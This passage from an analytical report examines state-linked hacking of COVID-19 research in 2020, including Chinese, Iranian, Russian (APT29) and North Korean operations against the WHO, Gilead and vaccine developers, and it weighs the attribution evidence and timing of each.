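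Government Technology called this the first detailed account of the breaches. It also reported that hackers broke into two Houston-area universities early in the pandemic, but the Justice Department dates the second intrusion to January 2021, so only the first falls within the early response to the virus.

Italy extradited Xu on 25 April 2026, and he had appeared in a Houston court by 27 April, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Prolific Chinese state-sponsored contract hacker extradited from Italy*. He faces nine counts, the most serious of which carry up to 20 years in prison. Zhang was still at large. Russian state news agency RIA Novosti's *Обвиняемый в кибершпионаже китаец предстанет перед судом в Хьюстоне* (2026), which drew on court records, gave 6 July 2026 as the jury trial date. It is unclear whether the trial took place then.

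Xu's family says he is only a technician at an information technology company, RIA Novosti reported. That is hard to reconcile with the prosecutors' claim that he was a general manager who supervised other hackers. Company records should make his position at Powerock fairly easy to establish. Proving that he sent the February 2020 messages may be harder, so the defence would have good reason to concentrate on them.

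### The FBI and CISA accuse China

The public knew none of this on 13 May 2020, when the FBI and CISA accused China of targeting American coronavirus research. Their short announcement, *People's Republic of China (PRC) Targeting of COVID-19 Research Organizations*, went further than the joint British-American warning of the previous week, which had not named a country. The FBI said it was investigating the "targeting and compromise" of American organisations by hackers affiliated with China and by "non-traditional collectors", who had tried to obtain intellectual property and public health data on vaccines, treatments and testing.

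The two agencies did not define "non-traditional collectors". American officials generally use the phrase for students, researchers, business people and others who gather information for a state without being professional spies. The announcement therefore covered recruitment and insider theft as well as hacking, and readers couldn't tell how much each contributed to the problem.

The agencies offered no evidence that an outsider could check. They didn't name the victims, say how many incidents there had been, or give dates. They also didn't describe the hackers' methods or publish technical traces, such as the addresses of servers the hackers used, that a laboratory could have looked for in its own logs. They probably withheld some of this deliberately, since details would have warned the suspects. But people then had to take the accusation on trust while the American and Chinese governments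 were blaming each other for the pandemic.

The most serious word in the announcement was "compromise", which meant that some of the attacks had worked. Li's alleged probes don't support that claim. The Texas mailboxes would support it only if the FBI already knew about them in May 2020, and prosecutors haven't disclosed when investigators found out. There may also have been other cases that never led to charges. A security consultant familiar with several hacking investigations involving leading biotech firms told Reuters that groups associated with the MSS were among the main forces targeting COVID-19 research worldwide, Focus Malaysia reported. The consultant was anonymous, so this is only modest support. Later reporting also tied Chinese hackers to the breach of the European medicines regulator.

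The indictment of Li and Dong, eight weeks after the announcement, supplied some of the missing evidence on targeting. All four of Li's alleged coronavirus probes had taken place by 12 May, the day before the FBI and CISA went public. The probes also support the announcement's first item of advice, that organisations should expect press attention for their coronavirus work to bring more hacking attempts. Li allegedly probed one company when it had been in the news for only one day, 102 days before the announcement.

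## Iran-linked phishing of the WHO and Gilead in spring 2020

When the FBI and CISA accused China in May 2020, journalists had already linked Iranian hackers to attempted breaches of the WHO and Gilead Sciences, the American maker of the antiviral drug remdesivir. Another group, possibly from East Asia, had built a copy of the WHO's email system. The evidence on all three operations comes from reporters, security researchers and mostly anonymous officials, so it is less complete than the prosecutors' account of Li's alleged probes. The table lists the operations from the strongest attribution to the weakest.

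| Target | First known activity in 2020 | First public report | Suspected group | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal email of WHO staff | 2 March | 2 April | Charming Kitten (Iran) | No success known to the WHO |
| Gilead executive | April, day unknown | 8 May | Charming Kitten (Iran) | Unknown |
| WHO's internal email | About 13 March | 23 March | DarkHotel (no state named) | Failed, according to the WHO |

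### Fake Google messages and fake interviews

On 2 March, hackers began sending messages that imitated Google's web services to the personal email accounts of WHO staff, trying to steal their passwords, four people briefed on the attacks told Reuters (*Hackers linked to Iran target WHO staff emails during coronavirus*, Reuters report carried by Arab News, 2020). Spies have long targeted officials' personal accounts, which the employer's defences don't cover and which often contain some work material.

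The evidence linking the hackers to Iran came partly from their other victims. Reuters found that the hackers had used the same malicious websites around the same time against American academics with ties to Iran, a group that interests Iran's government more than most. They had also impersonated a well-known researcher, much as alleged Iranian hackers had posed as CNN and *New York Times* journalists in earlier cases.

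Later in April, Google's Threat Analysis Group, which tracks government hackers, wrote that its findings corroborated the Reuters report. Google's *Findings on COVID-19 and online security threats* called the activity "consistent with" Charming Kitten. SecurityWeek's *Google Says Iran-Linked Hackers Targeted WHO* reports that experts believe the Iranian government sponsors this group, also tracked as APT35 and Phosphorus. Google's support matters because the company can see attacks on its users that reporters can't, but it didn't explain how it reached its judgement.

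A second wave began on 3 April, the day after the Reuters report. Bloomberg reviewed three of the emails for an article that Claims Journal ran as *Hackers Target WHO by Posing as Think Tank, Broadcaster* (2020). Two looked like BBC newsletters about the coronavirus. The third asked for an interview and came from a Gmail account in the name of Ilan Berman, senior vice president of the American Foreign Policy Council, a conservative think tank in Washington. Its link to the supposed interview questions led to a malicious site.

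Ohad Zaidenberg of the Israeli security company ClearSky thought the site was probably meant to steal passwords and two-factor codes, the one-time codes many services ask for at login. A victim who types both into a fake page lets the attacker log in to the real site, provided the attacker uses the code before it expires.

Zaidenberg concluded with high confidence that Charming Kitten had sent the emails, because the group had used the same domains in previous attacks. European security agencies had also warned the WHO. Two people told Bloomberg that one of these alerts linked the emails to Iran but described the senders only as "possibly state-sponsored". Reused domains are good evidence that the same people carried out two attacks, but weaker evidence of who employs them. Everyone was relying on older research into Charming Kitten to identify the employer.

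WHO spokesman Tarik Jasarevic confirmed the attacks on personal accounts but said the agency didn't know who was behind them. He said that none had succeeded "to the best of our knowledge", but the WHO doesn't run its employees' personal email, so it was in a poor position to know.

Iran denied involvement. A spokesman for its information technology ministry called the claims "sheer lies to put more pressure on Iran" and said the country was a victim of hacking. Like Vietnam, Iran would probably have denied the accusation whether or not it was true.

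The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of World Health Organization (WHO) Staff Emails* (2020) lists Iran as the suspected sponsor and classifies the incident as espionage. As with the Vietnamese case, it dates the incident to the month it was reported, April, although the phishing began in March.

Charming Kitten seems to have extended an existing phishing operation to the WHO. Berman told Bloomberg in May that he had been dealing with impersonators for about six months, which would mean they started before the outbreak. They had also used the Gmail account in his name to invite other people to conferences. In late February CERTFA, an organisation that tracks Iranian hackers, reported that Charming Kitten was posing as journalists who wanted interviews. Since the group was already impersonating people, adding WHO officials to its targets would have taken very little work.

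The evidence of a deliberate change of target is still stronger here than in APT32's email to the Chinese emergency ministry. Google's analysts described the targeting of international health organisations as new and specific to COVID-19, even though they had seen slightly less government-backed phishing overall in March than in January and February. In May, Google reported in *Updates about government-backed hacking and disinformation* (2020) that Charming Kitten was still attacking medical professionals, including WHO employees.

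### The Gilead executive

In April 2020, hackers sent a fake email login page to a senior Gilead executive who worked on legal and corporate affairs. Stubbs and Bing (2020) reported this in *Iran-linked hackers recently targeted coronavirus drugmaker Gilead*, based on an archived copy of the page from a public website that scans for malicious web addresses. Zaidenberg, who had investigated the attacks, told them the page was part of a wider attempt to get into Gilead employees' email with messages that impersonated journalists.

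Priscilla Moriuchi, a former National Security Agency analyst at the American security company Recorded Future, reviewed the archives and said the hackers had used infrastructure from earlier Charming Kitten attacks. Two other researchers, who spoke anonymously, linked the domains and servers to Iran.

The Gilead case is fairly strong, and anyone could check the archived page. It is slightly weaker than the WHO case because Google's two posts mention the WHO but not Gilead. The two attributions are also not fully independent, since Zaidenberg contributed to both.

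Stubbs and Bing couldn't determine whether any of the attempts had worked, whom the hackers were working for or what they wanted. Gilead declined to comment, citing a policy of not discussing cybersecurity. Alireza Miryousefi, a spokesman for Iran's mission to the United Nations, denied any involvement and said that Iran's cyber activities were "purely defensive".

Two people familiar with the matter also told Reuters that Gilead was one of the unnamed targets in the British-American warning of 5 May, but the warning may not have been about the Iranian attempt. If Gilead was the California company that Li allegedly probed on 1 February, hackers linked to two different states had tried to get into it within three months, and the warning could have referred to either attempt or both.

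### The copy of the WHO's email system

The attack that became public first has the weakest attribution. Alexander Urbelis, a lawyer and security expert who tracks suspicious domain registrations, had been following a group of hackers and saw them activate a site that mimicked the WHO's internal email system around 13 March. Satter, Stubbs and Bing (2020) made the attack public ten days later in *Elite hackers target WHO as coronavirus cyberattacks spike*. Flavio Aggio, the WHO's chief information security officer, confirmed that hackers had used the site to try to steal passwords from several employees. He said they had failed and that he didn't know who they were.

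Urbelis didn't know either. Two anonymous sources suspected DarkHotel, a group that has spied on officials and business executives since at least 2007. Security companies have traced many of its operations to East Asia, but Satter and colleagues did not name a government behind it, so no government had an accusation to deny. The hackers didn't answer emails.

Costin Raiu of the Moscow-based security company Kaspersky couldn't confirm that DarkHotel was responsible, but he said hackers had recently used the same infrastructure against other healthcare and humanitarian organisations. That makes it more likely that they wanted something connected with the pandemic, though it is weak evidence of their nationality.

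Reuters described this attack and the Iran-linked phishing as distinct, though some later coverage conflated them. Google's finding about Charming Kitten corroborated the April report about Iran, but Threatpost presented it as an alternative to the DarkHotel theory. Google had also seen Packrat, a South American group, send emails that linked to a fake WHO login page, so copying that page was not unique to any one group.

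Aggio could speak more confidently about the WHO's own email than Jasarevic could about personal accounts, but he too knew only about attempts that someone had noticed. An expert quoted in Sophos' *Hackers target WHO in phishing attack* said he would be "absolutely shocked" if about five states weren't already inside the WHO's network. He was guessing, but the guess isn't absurd given how often spies target United Nations agencies.

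### What Iran might have wanted

The WHO held early information from many governments, some of which told it more than they told the public. A person close to US intelligence told Reuters that spies would value countries' response plans, any word of effective treatments, and even the WHO's estimates of infection rates.

The choice of officials fits this. Hellard reported in *WHO doubles its security team as phishing attacks ramp up* that the main targets included WHO director-general Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus and Bruce Aylward, who had led a COVID-19 team in China. Hackers also tried persistently to get into the computers of a four-person WHO team in South Korea. Hellard didn't say which hackers targeted whom, so these choices can't be attributed to Iran in particular. But Aylward's email would have been a good place to start for someone trying to find out what the WHO privately thought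 of China's figures.

Iran had urgent reasons to want such information. It announced its first cases on 19 February, 12 days before the phishing of WHO staff began, and by early May it had recorded the highest death toll in the Middle East. The virus had also reached the leadership's inner circle. Like Vietnam in January, Iran could have acted at once on a reliable account of how the disease spread or which measures worked, though Vietnam was trying to keep the virus out and Iran already had a severe outbreak.

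Gilead had a treatment, remdesivir, which offered Iran help for people who were already ill, something a vaccine project couldn't yet do. The drug was in several international trials that spring, and at the start of May the US Food and Drug Administration authorised its emergency use in severe cases. Reuters called it the only treatment so far proven to help, but Gilead wrote that its safety and efficacy were "not yet established". With early trial results, Iranian doctors would have known whether the drug was worth pursuing.

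Sanctions may have made Gilead a more attractive target. The United States had reimposed broad sanctions on Iran in 2018, after leaving the nuclear agreement. Medicines were formally exempt, but many banks avoided Iranian payments, so Iran couldn't count on buying a scarce new American drug. This would have given it a reason to look for Gilead's production methods or the company's plans for which countries to supply. This motive is an inference from Iran's circumstances, and the reporting on the phishing contains no direct evidence for it.

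Moriuchi argued that access to staff email alone could give Iran an advantage in developing treatments, but that seems optimistic for this mailbox. Its owner was an executive in legal and corporate affairs, so it is more likely to have held contracts, licensing discussions and correspondence with governments than laboratory data. Gilead also warned that shortages of raw materials could reduce how much remdesivir it made, so a stolen recipe wouldn't have let Iran produce the drug quickly. The mailbox would have been more useful for learning about supply or for sending convincing emails to the executive's colleagues.

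An official at a European biotech company told Reuters that the industry was on "red alert" and taking extra precautions, such as doing all vaccine-trial work on computers disconnected from the internet. This would protect trial data from phishing, but executives could still be phished because they need email.

### The WHO's figures and the leaked passwords

WHO officials made three statements in about a month on how much the attacks had grown, each using a different measure.

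| Date in 2020 | What the WHO said | What it was counting | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March | Attempts "have more than doubled" | Attempts to compromise the WHO, plus impersonations of it to target others | Not stated |
| About 22 April | From one a month to eight in April | Security alerts | Earlier months |
| 23 April | "more than five times the number directed at the Organization" | "Cyberattacks", undefined | "the same period last year" |

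When Aggio gave Reuters the March figure, he also said there were "no hard numbers". His figure combined attacks on the WHO with emails that used its name to deceive other people. Criminals commonly sent such emails, and North Korean hackers did too.

The April alerts that Bernardo Mariano, the WHO's chief information officer, described to Bloomberg came from authorities in Israel, the European Union, Britain and Switzerland, as well as from Interpol and Microsoft. The number of alerts depended on how closely those bodies were watching as well as on how often hackers attacked.

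The fivefold figure comes from a WHO news release of 23 April, which Healthcare Purchasing News' *WHO reports fivefold increase in cyberattacks, urges vigilance* reproduced almost word for word. The WHO didn't say which weeks or months it was comparing or whether one phishing email counted as an attack, and it didn't distinguish attacks by states from attacks by criminals. The reports of "doubled" in March and "five times" in April don't show that attacks grew over that month, because the two statements have different baselines and count different things.

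The workload of the WHO's security staff had clearly risen. The WHO doubled its security team, hired five security companies and closed some systems to keep hackers out. "We don't have the capacity to sustain this for very long," Mariano told Bloomberg.

The release also addressed a leak of staff passwords. Press Herald's *Email addresses and passwords allegedly from NIH, WHO and Gates Foundation* (2020) reports that on 19 and 20 April, anonymous activists posted nearly 25,000 email addresses and passwords allegedly belonging to those three organisations and others. SITE Intelligence Group, which monitors extremists, counted 2,732 WHO entries. Neo-Nazis and other far-right extremists spread the lists and called for a harassment campaign.

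Robert Potter, an Australian security expert, said he had used the leaked details to get into WHO computer systems. He called the WHO's password security "appalling" and said 48 people had chosen "password" as their password.

The WHO said that some 450 of the leaked addresses and passwords were active, but that they had not put its systems at risk because the data wasn't recent. Infosecurity Magazine's *WHO* noted the tension between these claims. Perhaps the WHO meant that about 450 of the email accounts were still in use but their passwords had changed. The WHO admitted that the leak had affected an older extranet used by current and retired staff and outside partners, which may be the system Potter got into. Mariano maintained that hackers hadn't broken into the WHO itself and that the passwords had leaked through other websites, according to The Star's *Hackers target top officials at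 World Health Organisation* (2020).

The WHO passwords were posted seven weeks after the Iran-linked phishing began, so their release can't have prompted it. Potter thought they came from a hack in 2016, although SITE had found no firm proof of this. If he was right, whoever had the list may have had access to the WHO for about four years before the pandemic made that access worth using.

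## Russian intelligence and vaccine developers: the APT29 advisory of July 2020

In the NCSC's *Advisory* (2020), published on 16 July, British and Canadian intelligence agencies accused APT29, a Russian hacking group, of trying to steal research from vaccine developers in Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom. They also warned that the group might be keeping stolen passwords until they became useful.

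APT29, also called Cozy Bear or the Dukes, mainly spies on governments, diplomats, think tanks, healthcare bodies and energy companies. According to Fox and Kelion of BBC News, its earlier alleged victims include the Democratic National Committee during the 2016 US election and Norway's foreign and defence ministries in 2017.

### What the agencies claimed

In the advisory, the NCSC and Canada's Communications Security Establishment (CSE), the intelligence agency that includes the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, judged that APT29 was "almost certainly part of the Russian intelligence services". The US National Security Agency (NSA) agreed. CISA endorsed only the advisory's technical details and defensive advice, although CSE listed CISA among the supporters of the attribution in a statement the same day.

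The agencies said that APT29 was "almost certainly" part of Russian intelligence, which Fox and Kelion reported meant a probability of more than 95%. The agencies were slightly less sure of the motive, writing that the hackers were "highly likely" to be after information on the development and testing of vaccines. They gave no probability for the claim that APT29 had carried out these particular attacks. They linked the group to two pieces of malware, WellMess and WellMail, which nobody had publicly connected with it before, but they didn't explain how.

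Private researchers couldn't confirm that APT29 was behind the WellMess malware. David Emm of Kaspersky said in *NCSC report on APT group CozyBear* (2020) that the company had found no servers, code or distinctive methods that tied WellMess to a known group. The consulting firm PwC (2020) couldn't definitively tie it to anyone either, but noticed that it resembled Seaduke, an older APT29 tool. Both programs put information about their messages in encrypted cookies and exchanged data with the attackers through intermediate servers. Other groups use these techniques too, so the resemblance is only modest support for the link to APT29.

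The attribution is still probably right. Emily Taylor of the think tank Chatham House told BBC News that security services usually hedge much more if they have any doubt. In April 2021 the American and British governments went further and named the SVR, Russia's civilian foreign intelligence service. CISA joined the accusation in NSA, CISA and FBI's *Russian SVR Targets U.S. and Allied Networks* (2021). In February 2024, NCSC officials and their partners still listed the vaccine attacks among the SVR's activities. But these later statements come largely from the same agencies, so they add less confirmation than independent statements would.

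Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said Russia had "nothing at all to do with these attempts". Andrey Kelin, the Russian ambassador in London, said there was "no sense" in the accusation and that it was impossible to link hackers to any one country, according to KFF Health News' *Russia Tries To Distance Itself From Cyberattack Allegations*. Kelin's second claim is too strong, since reused servers or code sometimes reveal who hackers are. But attribution was the weak point in the public case, because the agencies had shown outsiders very little of how they reached their conclusion.

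Agencies from the three countries named as victims wrote the advisory, so its list of victims probably reflects who was investigating. Emm said Kaspersky had documented WellMess attacks on companies and government institutions in the Middle East and North Africa, and on an IT company in Europe. Another Russian group, which Microsoft calls Strontium, also targeted vaccine researchers in 2020. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told BBC News that Russia, Britain, America and China were all trying to steal such material "all the time". Those governments are unlikely to publish advisories about their own hackers.

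### From a scan to the vaccine files

According to the NCSC, the hackers first scanned the vaccine organisations' internet addresses for vulnerable systems. This was more selective than the group's usual worldwide scanning, since somebody had to choose the organisations and look up their addresses. The hackers then used publicly available attack code against the weaknesses they found. They had succeeded with flaws in Citrix, Pulse Secure and FortiGate products, which let staff connect remotely, and in the Zimbra email system. All four flaws have catalogue numbers from 2018 or 2019, so the group didn't have to discover new ones.

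APT29 also used spear phishing, which is phishing aimed at chosen recipients, to get passwords for an organisation's login pages. Once inside a system, it tried to collect genuine usernames and passwords so it could return looking like an ordinary user.

The hackers installed their own malware in only some cases. One program, WellMess, lets an outsider run commands on the infected machine and copy files to and from it. A simpler one, WellMail, runs scripts and sends the results to a server whose address is built into the program. The agencies published technical traces that organisations could use to search for both. But an organisation that found neither might still have had a hacker logging in with a stolen password.

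The NCSC also described a program it named SoreFang, which had used the same server as a WellMess sample and probably attacked devices made by Sangfor. DarkHotel, which two anonymous sources suspected of imitating the WHO's email system, had reportedly attacked Sangfor devices too, so the agencies warned readers not to attribute every such attack to APT29.

The best evidence that the hackers specifically wanted vaccine research came nine months later, in *Russian Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) Cyber Operations* (2021), by the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. The two agencies wrote that the hackers, once on a network, went for each organisation's vaccine research repository and the servers that manage user accounts and permissions. Hackers who had got in through a general sweep would have had little reason to go for the vaccine files every time.

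The FBI and DHS called these intrusions a departure from the group's habits. Since 2018 the SVR had been moving from victims' own networks to their cloud email, where it was less likely to be noticed, but in the vaccine intrusions it mostly went after files on the organisations' own servers. The two agencies thought this probably showed that its methods were evolving, though a simpler explanation is that the laboratories kept their research on those servers.

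### How stored access speeds up a response

The group's broad scanning could give it access to many systems it had no immediate use for. In the advisory's most important sentence for the question of timing, the NCSC wrote that the group might keep the stolen credentials "in the event that they become more relevant to their requirements in the future".

Breaking in is usually the hardest part of an operation to schedule, because it may depend on a flaw the laboratory hasn't fixed or on somebody answering a phishing email. Hackers with a store of passwords have already done this part, so if their government decides it wants vaccine research, they can search their list for laboratories and may be reading a scientist's email the same day.

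The store doesn't need to cover many organisations. CIDRAP counted 27 vaccines in human trials in late July 2020. Suppose that each belonged to a different organisation, and that a hacking group had a 5% chance of already having access to each. If those chances were independent, the probability that the group had access to at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%. The 5% is invented, and the chances would be linked, since many organisations use the same vulnerable products. But a spy who would accept any good vaccine project is still much better placed than one who needs a particular company's files.

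Stored access also makes the onset lag hard to measure, because the only new event is a login with a valid password, which few organisations would notice. Investigators who traced the break-in would find that it began before the pandemic and might conclude that it had nothing to do with the virus.

Hackers may keep or regain access after a victim patches the original flaw or tries to remove them. The NSA, CISA and FBI warned in 2021 that patching a device does nothing about credentials stolen before the patch, and they advised organisations to change passwords and review accounts regularly. In one undated case that the FBI and DHS described, the SVR got in through the Citrix flaw when it was still a zero-day, meaning that attackers were using it before a fix existed. The victim tried to remove the hackers without having found how they got in, and they came back through the same flaw.

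Stored access stops working over time, as Li allegedly found when he returned to old victims and could no longer get in. Organisations change passwords, replace equipment and start requiring a second login code, so a group has to keep adding to its store. This would be a good reason for the group to scan widely even when it has no particular target.

The NCSC wrote only that APT29 "may" keep such a store. In the vaccine attacks it described, the group instead scanned chosen organisations afresh and then broke in. No agency has published a case in which APT29 used an old password to get into a vaccine developer's systems. But that kind of intrusion would have been harder to detect than a new break-in, so the lack of published cases is only weak evidence that none happened.

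The SVR's other operations make the idea more believable. According to the FBI and DHS, the service was also using tampered SolarWinds software to expand its access to numerous networks in the spring and summer of 2020, while the attacks on vaccine developers were going on. The British and American advisory *Further TTPs associated with SVR cyber actors* (NCSC, 2021) describes how the service then selected a much smaller number of victims from the networks it could already enter, based on its intelligence priorities.

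More recent evidence is mixed. FBI, NSA, CNMF and NCSC-UK's *Update on SVR Cyber Operations and Vulnerability Exploitation* (2024) divides the SVR's victims into "targets of intent", which it chooses for their information, and "targets of opportunity", which happen to have vulnerable systems. The agencies wrote that the SVR was still scanning on a mass scale, but that it used the opportunistic victims to host its servers or to reach other organisations. This differs from keeping a laboratory's passwords until its research becomes interesting, although the same collection of passwords could serve both purposes.

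### When the activity grew

In July 2020, the agencies wrote that APT29 had targeted vaccine developers "throughout 2020". They probably meant this loosely, because there was almost nothing to steal in the first ten days of January, before the genome was public. PoliticsHome's *Britain accuses Russia of ‘despicable’ cyber-attacks on coronavirus vaccine development* reported that the attacks had taken place over the previous five months, which puts the start around mid-February, and that they were fairly few and highly targeted.

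Japan's computer emergency team, JPCERT, first described the WellMess malware in July 2018, well before the pandemic. David Emm of Kaspersky said that hackers had used it sporadically since then. From March 2020, Kaspersky noticed an increase in the number of WellMess command-and-control servers, which Emm called a potential new wave of activity.

PwC found two server programs, one for WellMess and one for WellMail. Both were first seen on 4 May 2020, about 22 minutes apart, so the same person may well have submitted them to a malware collection. The hackers must have written the programs before that date, but it isn't clear how long before.

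| Evidence | Earliest date in 2020 | Days after the genome was public (11 January) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Throughout 2020", read literally | 1 January | None (10 days before) | Probably loose wording |
| "Five months" of attacks, in PoliticsHome | About 16 February | 36 | Source not given |
| More WellMess servers, seen by Kaspersky | March | 50 to 80 | Victims not identified |
| Server programs found by PwC | 4 May | 114 | Date of discovery only |

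More servers don't necessarily mean more attacks on vaccine developers, because Kaspersky had seen other victims too. That winter, newly published flaws in remote-access products had also given hackers more ways to break in, whatever they were looking for.

A second analysis by PwC (2020) connects the malware to COVID-19 more directly. The malware's developers had left file paths in their programs, and most of the paths contained a number that PwC presumed went up by one with each new target. The highest number PwC saw was 73, so the two programs may have had 73 targets. However, the samples went back to 2019, and many of the targets probably had nothing to do with vaccines.

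Some paths contained a name instead of a number. According to PwC, two of the names probably refer to a Canadian vaccine research company and to a university that had set up a centre for epidemic research with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The names are the best evidence from outside government that the hackers using WellMess and WellMail chose coronavirus researchers as targets. The university is probably in China, in which case the targeting went beyond the three countries in the advisory. The company could be the unnamed one hacked in mid-April.

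Together, this evidence suggests the campaign began between mid-February and the end of March. The estimate depends heavily on PoliticsHome's figure of five months, and it would be too late if APT29 had already been using old passwords to read researchers' email.

### After the exposure

The hackers responded to the advisory by changing their tools, but they didn't leave. The NCSC wrote in May 2021 that they had started using Sliver, a free program that security testers use to simulate attacks. They probably did so to keep access to organisations where they had already installed WellMess or WellMail. At least some victims were therefore still compromised when the advisory came out, and a laboratory that searched only for the malware described in July 2020 could have missed Sliver.

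The hackers didn't entirely abandon WellMess either. In July 2021 the security company RiskIQ found more than 30 active WellMess servers, which it attributed to APT29 with high confidence, SecurityWeek reported. The Hacker News (2021) added that one had apparently been running since 9 October 2020, 85 days after the advisory. RiskIQ found no malware communicating with the servers and couldn't tell whom the hackers were targeting, so its findings are not evidence that attacks on vaccine developers continued into 2021.

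The NCSC seems to think the SVR had mostly stopped targeting vaccine research by May 2021, when it described the 2020 activity as "time-bound", in contrast to the SVR's standing interest in governments, think tanks and energy. This makes sense, since the most urgent question, which vaccines worked, had largely been answered in public by then. But hackers who lose interest in a laboratory's vaccine files can still keep its passwords.

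### The unnamed victims and the Sputnik V allegation

The agencies didn't name any of the organisations that APT29 attacked. PoliticsHome reported that British authorities were alerting researchers at Oxford and Imperial College London, which were both working on vaccines, but these warnings don't show that the hackers got into either university.

It is also unclear what the hackers took. The FBI and DHS wrote that the hackers targeted the research repositories, but didn't say whether they copied anything. The UK government's *UK condemns Russian Intelligence Services over vaccine cyber attacks* (2020) says that the Russian services "have been collecting information" on vaccine development, which sounds like successful theft. But in the same statement Dominic Raab, then foreign secretary, spoke only of "targeting". The agencies also disagreed on whether the attacks had slowed the research.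 The NCSC told reporters that they hadn't, while CSE wrote that the attacks "serve to hinder response efforts".

Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine on 11 August 2020, less than four weeks after the advisory and before any large trial had shown that it worked. People wondered whether stolen research had helped.

On 11 October 2021, the British tabloid the *Sun* claimed that security services had told ministers that Russia stole the blueprint of the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine and used it to help create Sputnik V. The data was reportedly "stolen by a foreign agent in person", as quoted in *Russia furiously denies stealing AstraZeneca 'blueprint' to make Sputnik V COVID-19 vaccine* (Meyer, 2021). If the story is true, a human spy stole the data, so the theft doesn't show whether APT29's hacking succeeded.

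The *Sun*'s report was thinly sourced. Gizmodo pointed out that it relied on unnamed officials and gave no details of the alleged espionage beyond mentioning the hacking accusations of 2020. Taylor (2021), in *Minister refuses to deny whether Russian spies 'stole' Oxford vaccine blueprint*, reported that Home Office minister Damian Hinds would not comment on the claim and spoke only in general terms about "state activity" in industrial espionage. Ministers often refuse to discuss intelligence matters, though some readers took his refusal as a hint that the story was true. Pharmaceutical Technology reported that AstraZeneca declined to comment.

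The Russian Direct Investment Fund, the state fund that backed Sputnik V, called the story a "blatant lie based on anonymous sources". It said the claim made no scientific sense because the two vaccines use different platforms (Interfax, *RDIF dismisses UK tabloid's allegations of using AstraZeneca's formula*, 2021). Russian media then claimed that another British tabloid, the *Daily Express*, had retracted the story. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, found that the article containing the fund's denial also repeated the claim that British security services had proof of the theft.

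The fund's scientific argument is partly right. Both vaccines carry the gene for the coronavirus's spike protein into cells using an adenovirus, a common type of virus, altered so that it can't multiply. But Sputnik V uses two human adenoviruses, one for each dose, and the Oxford vaccine uses one from chimpanzees, so Sputnik V is not a copy. Oxford's production methods or early trial results could still have helped a team working on a similar vaccine.

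Russian scientists began testing Sputnik V on people in June 2020, so any stolen data that shaped its design must have reached them by that spring. Data stolen later could have helped only with production or the trials.

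## North Korean groups and vaccine makers in late 2020

On 13 November 2020, three months after Russia approved Sputnik V, Microsoft published *Cyberattacks targeting health care must stop*. It accused a second Russian group and two North Korean groups of attacking vaccine researchers. North Korea had faced few such accusations until then. Microsoft wrote that the three groups had targeted seven prominent companies "in recent months", in Canada, France, India, South Korea and the United States. Most of the seven were vaccine makers with candidates in clinical trials. One was a research organisation involved in trials, and another had developed a COVID-19 test.

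Microsoft called the Russian group Strontium and the North Korean groups Zinc and Cerium. Strontium tried to guess its way into accounts by password spraying and by brute force, in which an attacker tries huge numbers of passwords until one works. Zinc mostly tried to steal passwords too, but its hackers did so by posing as recruiters and sending fake job descriptions. Cerium's hackers posed as WHO representatives in emails about COVID-19.

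CyberScoop's *Russian, North Korean hackers targeted COVID-19 vaccine researchers* identifies Strontium as Fancy Bear, which Western governments say is part of Russian military intelligence, and Zinc as Lazarus Group, known for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and for stealing money. Microsoft had not mentioned Cerium publicly before.

Microsoft said its products had blocked the majority of the attacks and that it had offered help where attacks succeeded. *Hackers are trying to disrupt and steal COVID-19 vaccine research* (Pressman, 2020) noted that Microsoft gave no details of the successes. The meaning of "majority" depends on what Microsoft counted as an attack. If it counted one per company, at most three of the seven were compromised. But brute force can involve millions of login attempts, and an attacker needs only one to work. If Microsoft was counting attempts, it could have blocked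 nearly all of them and hackers could still have got into every company.

Microsoft didn't say which group attacked which company, so it is unknown how many of the seven companies North Korean groups attacked. The date of the post is a poor guide to when the attacks happened, because Microsoft probably timed the post to support its president, Brad Smith, who was speaking at the Paris Peace Forum that day to urge governments to protect healthcare from hackers.

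### Fake recruiters and fake login pages

Earlier in November, the American security company Cybereason had described new spyware from Kimsuky, a group that has probably worked for the North Korean state since 2012. Park (2020) reported that the group's targets included companies working on COVID-19 vaccines. Cybereason linked the spyware to Kimsuky because it resembled and shared an IP address with BabyShark, an older Kimsuky program.

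The next report concerned AstraZeneca, the British company producing the Oxford vaccine. In Reuters' *Suspected North Korean hackers pose as recruiters to target vaccine firm AstraZeneca*, published in late November, two anonymous sources said that hackers had approached its staff on LinkedIn and WhatsApp in the preceding weeks with fake job offers, then sent them job descriptions containing malicious code. The disguise was clever because recruiters often contact strangers and send them documents, and an employee who is thinking of leaving has good reason not to tell colleagues. Messages on LinkedIn and WhatsApp also avoid the filters on company email.

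One source said the hackers had approached a "broad set of people", including staff working on COVID-19. The attempts apparently failed. The sources linked the tools and techniques to a campaign that American officials had already attributed to North Korea, but they didn't name a group. The job offers resemble Zinc's, which makes Lazarus a plausible suspect. But Britain wasn't among the five countries Microsoft listed, so AstraZeneca may well have been an additional target.

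On 2 December, the *Wall Street Journal* and Reuters each published a longer list of targets. Bloomberg's *N. Korean Hackers Said to Have Targeted J&J, Novavax* (2020) reports that, according to the *Journal*'s sources, North Korean hackers had targeted at least six companies since August: AstraZeneca, the American companies Johnson & Johnson and Novavax, and the South Korean companies Genexine, Shin Poong and Celltrion. Satter and Stubbs (2020) of Reuters named the same six and added the South Korean drug company Boryung, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and the University of Tübingen in Germany. Four people who had investigated the attacks told Reuters that the attempts began in September.

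The hackers registered web addresses that imitated the organisations' login pages and tried to trick staff into entering their passwords. Satter and Stubbs found in public internet records that the US government and security researchers had already tied the domains and servers to a North Korean campaign. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the *Journal*'s sources also relied on digital traces from earlier North Korean operations. The suspected group was Kimsuky, according to CyberScoop's *North Korean hackers ramp up coronavirus vaccine targeting*.

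These lists overlap with Microsoft's. A person familiar with the matter told Satter and Stubbs that Microsoft's experts had spotted some of the fake login pages, and that this helped prompt the company's November alert. Adding Microsoft's seven companies to Reuters' nine organisations would therefore probably count some victims twice. The group names are also hard to match, because Microsoft's post doesn't mention Kimsuky and none of these reports explains how Kimsuky relates to Cerium.

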